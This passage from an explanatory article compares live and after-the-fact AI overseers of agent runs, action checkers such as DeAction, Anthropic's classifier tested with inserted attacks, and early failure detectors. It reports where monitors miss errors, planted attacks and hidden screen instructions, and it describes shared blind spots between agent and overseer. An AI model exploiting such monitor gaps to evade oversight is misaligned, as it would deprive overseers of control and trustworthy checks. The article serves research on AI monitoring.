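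Four models took both roles on the 62 failures. The last column shows how often they intervened as live overseers in 25 runs that were going to succeed.

| Model | After the fact | Live | Difference (95% interval) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) | 3 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) | 8 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) | 2 of 25 |
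| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) | 1 of 25 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse live than after the fact. The other three may also differ between the two roles, since their intervals allow gaps of about ten points. Even after the fact, the best of all 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored only 51.3, and there were five failures that no model repaired. Many errors were therefore hard to fix with one action, even for an overseer with the full record and no time pressure.

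### The advantage of knowing that a run failed

An overseer reviewing a run it knows has failed doesn't have to decide whether to raise an alarm. It also sees how the run ended, including anything the agent left undone. A live overseer that can intervene only once has to choose between acting on a weak suspicion and waiting while the agent takes irreversible actions.

GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have intervened too early. It intervened in all 62 failing runs, so a failure to notice problems can't explain its low score. In 40% of those runs, it intervened before the step it chose when it had the full record. Most of its live interventions also told the agent to look something up, such as a policy or an order, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. The other live overseers gave this kind of instruction about half as often.

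An overseer can therefore intervene in a failing run without catching the error. Counting only interventions would have given GPT-6.1 Sol a perfect catch rate.

In the after-the-fact tests, the reviewer could also undo an error, which real reviewers can rarely do. The software could return to the moment before a bad email was sent, but a real customer would already have read it. The scores therefore measure how well a model can diagnose and correct an error, not how much harm it would prevent.

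False alarms did little damage in this office because the agents usually completed the task anyway. But only 25 of the 87 runs succeeded, so GPT-6.1 Sol's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%. The other 62 runs failed, which is far too many to be representative. If only one run in 100 failed and the model still intervened in 12% of the successful ones, it would make about 12 needless interventions for every failing run it interrupted.

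The results also call for caution because all 62 failures came from small models, 41 of them from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts yielded only three repeated failures, none stable enough to use. The results therefore apply to errors that weak agents make consistently. A stronger agent's errors may be rarer and harder to recognise. A real office also has messier rules than a simulation with one exact answer.

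### Checking every action

A live overseer can also check every action instead of saving its one intervention for the right moment. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built such a checker, called DeAction, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It works in two stages:

- A quick check approves actions that are clearly a normal part of the task, such as opening the email program to send an email.
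- A slower analysis of the remaining actions looks for hidden malicious instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do and predicts its consequences. It then compares the action with the user's request.

If the checker rejects an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent proposes another action. The checker approved 45% of actions at the quick stage. Checking took an average of 7.2 seconds per step, a quarter of the total time.

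On a set of 2,264 actions that people had labelled, the best version caught 77% of the bad ones, and 90% of its objections were correct. It therefore wrongly objected to about 7% of the good actions, and its sensitivity (*d′*) was about 2.2. A rough estimate for Anthropic's human testers is 0.8, but the two tests used very different actions.

The high share of correct objections depends on the test set, in which 44% of the actions were bad. If one action in 1,000 were bad, as in the earlier example, only about 1% of the same checker's objections would be correct. False alarms don't make a machine less attentive, but they slow the agent down and may lead the user to switch the checker off.

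DeAction caught hidden malicious instructions more easily than the agent's own mistakes. An attack usually leaves suspicious text on the screen, but a mistake may look like a sensible step towards a slightly different goal. Ning and colleagues traced some of the checker's errors to misreading where the agent was about to click, and others to too narrow a reading of what the task required.

Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code caught 89% of the planted commands, while human testers caught 13.6%, but those commands were clearly dangerous. For a harder test, the company worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic revised the classifier, it missed 7% of the test attacks, down from 12%.

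The classifier also improved on test attacks that stayed hidden from Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from knowing the attacks in advance. The revised version caught about half of the hidden attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points.

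The main change was to give the classifier more context, such as whether code was being sent to a public or a private location. The same command can be a leak in one case and routine in the other, so the added context should help the classifier tell them apart rather than merely make it block more. Anthropic did not publish false-alarm rates from before and after the revision, which are needed to confirm this. The classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, but nobody has reported how many of those blocks were justified.

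After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for permission if the agent can't make progress. The user then takes over in the sessions where the machine has had the most trouble, perhaps after hours of not watching. Bainbridge described this situation, although answering a prompt takes less skill than flying an aircraft.

### How early a failure shows

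An action checker has to recognise one bad step, but some failures develop slowly through steps that look harmless. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could predict failure from the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a run. It scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen failing run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the paper set 0.70 as the bar for a useful warning.

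The results depended on the task. On coding runs, one detector reached 0.74 after a quarter of the run. On runs where an agent dealt with a customer, no detector reached 0.70 even with the complete record, so more time would not have helped an overseer who relied on these detectors.

The coding result is also less impressive than it looks, because a detector that used only the size of the record did even better, at 0.79. Failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter, and the size of a run's first quarter indicates its full length. A live overseer can't use this cue, because she doesn't know when a run has reached its first quarter.

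Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used a different method that suggests why early warning is difficult. They repeatedly restarted coding agents from intermediate points in 47 failed runs and measured how often the agents still succeeded. The biggest drop in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through, usually before the agent had changed any code. The agent had often just read a file and adopted a wrong explanation of the problem.

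The exact location of the drop is uncertain because the chance of success declined gradually in many runs. But if the general pattern holds, the cause often comes well before any visible sign. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) also found that the steps most relevant to a failure were few and tended to come late. In the chain of probabilities, P(V) is low when a correction would save the most work.

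These measurements show that the agent rarely recovers on its own after the drop, but not that the run can't be saved. In ReplayRCA, overseers repaired many failures at the final step, often by adding or correcting a single action. Late correction works for an unsent email, but a coding agent that has built everything on a wrong explanation may have to start again.

An outside monitor can help while an agent is still working. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a second model predicted failure better than the agent's own stated confidence halfway through a search task, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.56. At the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUC of 0.93 against the monitor's 0.81. This result comes from a single pairing of models, but it suggests that a user should not rely on an agent to report early that it is likely to fail.

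### Shared blind spots

A machine overseer may miss an agent's error because it has the same weakness. Many models learn from similar text, and an agent and its overseer may be the same model with different instructions. A second machine would then add little protection, just as a third pilot adds little when all three trust the autothrottle.

Shen and colleagues found some evidence for this worry when they asked several models to mark the first mistake in 57 coding runs. Two models from the GPT-6 family chose the same step in 52 of them, whereas two older OpenAI models agreed in only 21. But both GPT-6 models also marked a "mistake" in eight of the ten successful runs, so their agreement was not reliable confirmation that they were right.

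In ReplayRCA, by contrast, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the second-best of five live overseers, with an average repair of 43.5 points on the failing runs, even though it had produced two-thirds of the failures. It evidently could recognise many of its own errors. But it reasoned at length before every decision as an overseer, whereas it had worked without extended reasoning as an agent. Extra reasoning can catch a careless mistake, but it may not help if the model misunderstands the rules in both roles.

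A common reply is that people and machines can check different things. A program can read every command and look up where a file is going, while a person knows what she wanted the agent to do. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. This suggests that they engage more with plans, which they are better placed to judge, but it doesn't show that they reject the right ones.

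The reply describes what a good arrangement of person and machine could do, but adding a person doesn't always produce one. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers answered the same question as the classifier and added almost nothing. The person has to answer a different question than the machine does, and needs the information to answer it.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend using a monitor to decide which finished runs a person should read first. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs failed and a reviewer has time for 500. If she chooses at random, she will open about five of the failures. If she starts with the runs a detector rates as riskiest, and the risk scores follow normal distributions, she will open about 32 if the detector's AUC is 0.80, as on the coding runs in CatchBench, and about 15 if it is 0.67, as for the best detector on the customer runs. Even at the higher AUC, about 468 of the 500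 runs she reads will be sound, so she will still need to stay alert through long stretches without a failure.
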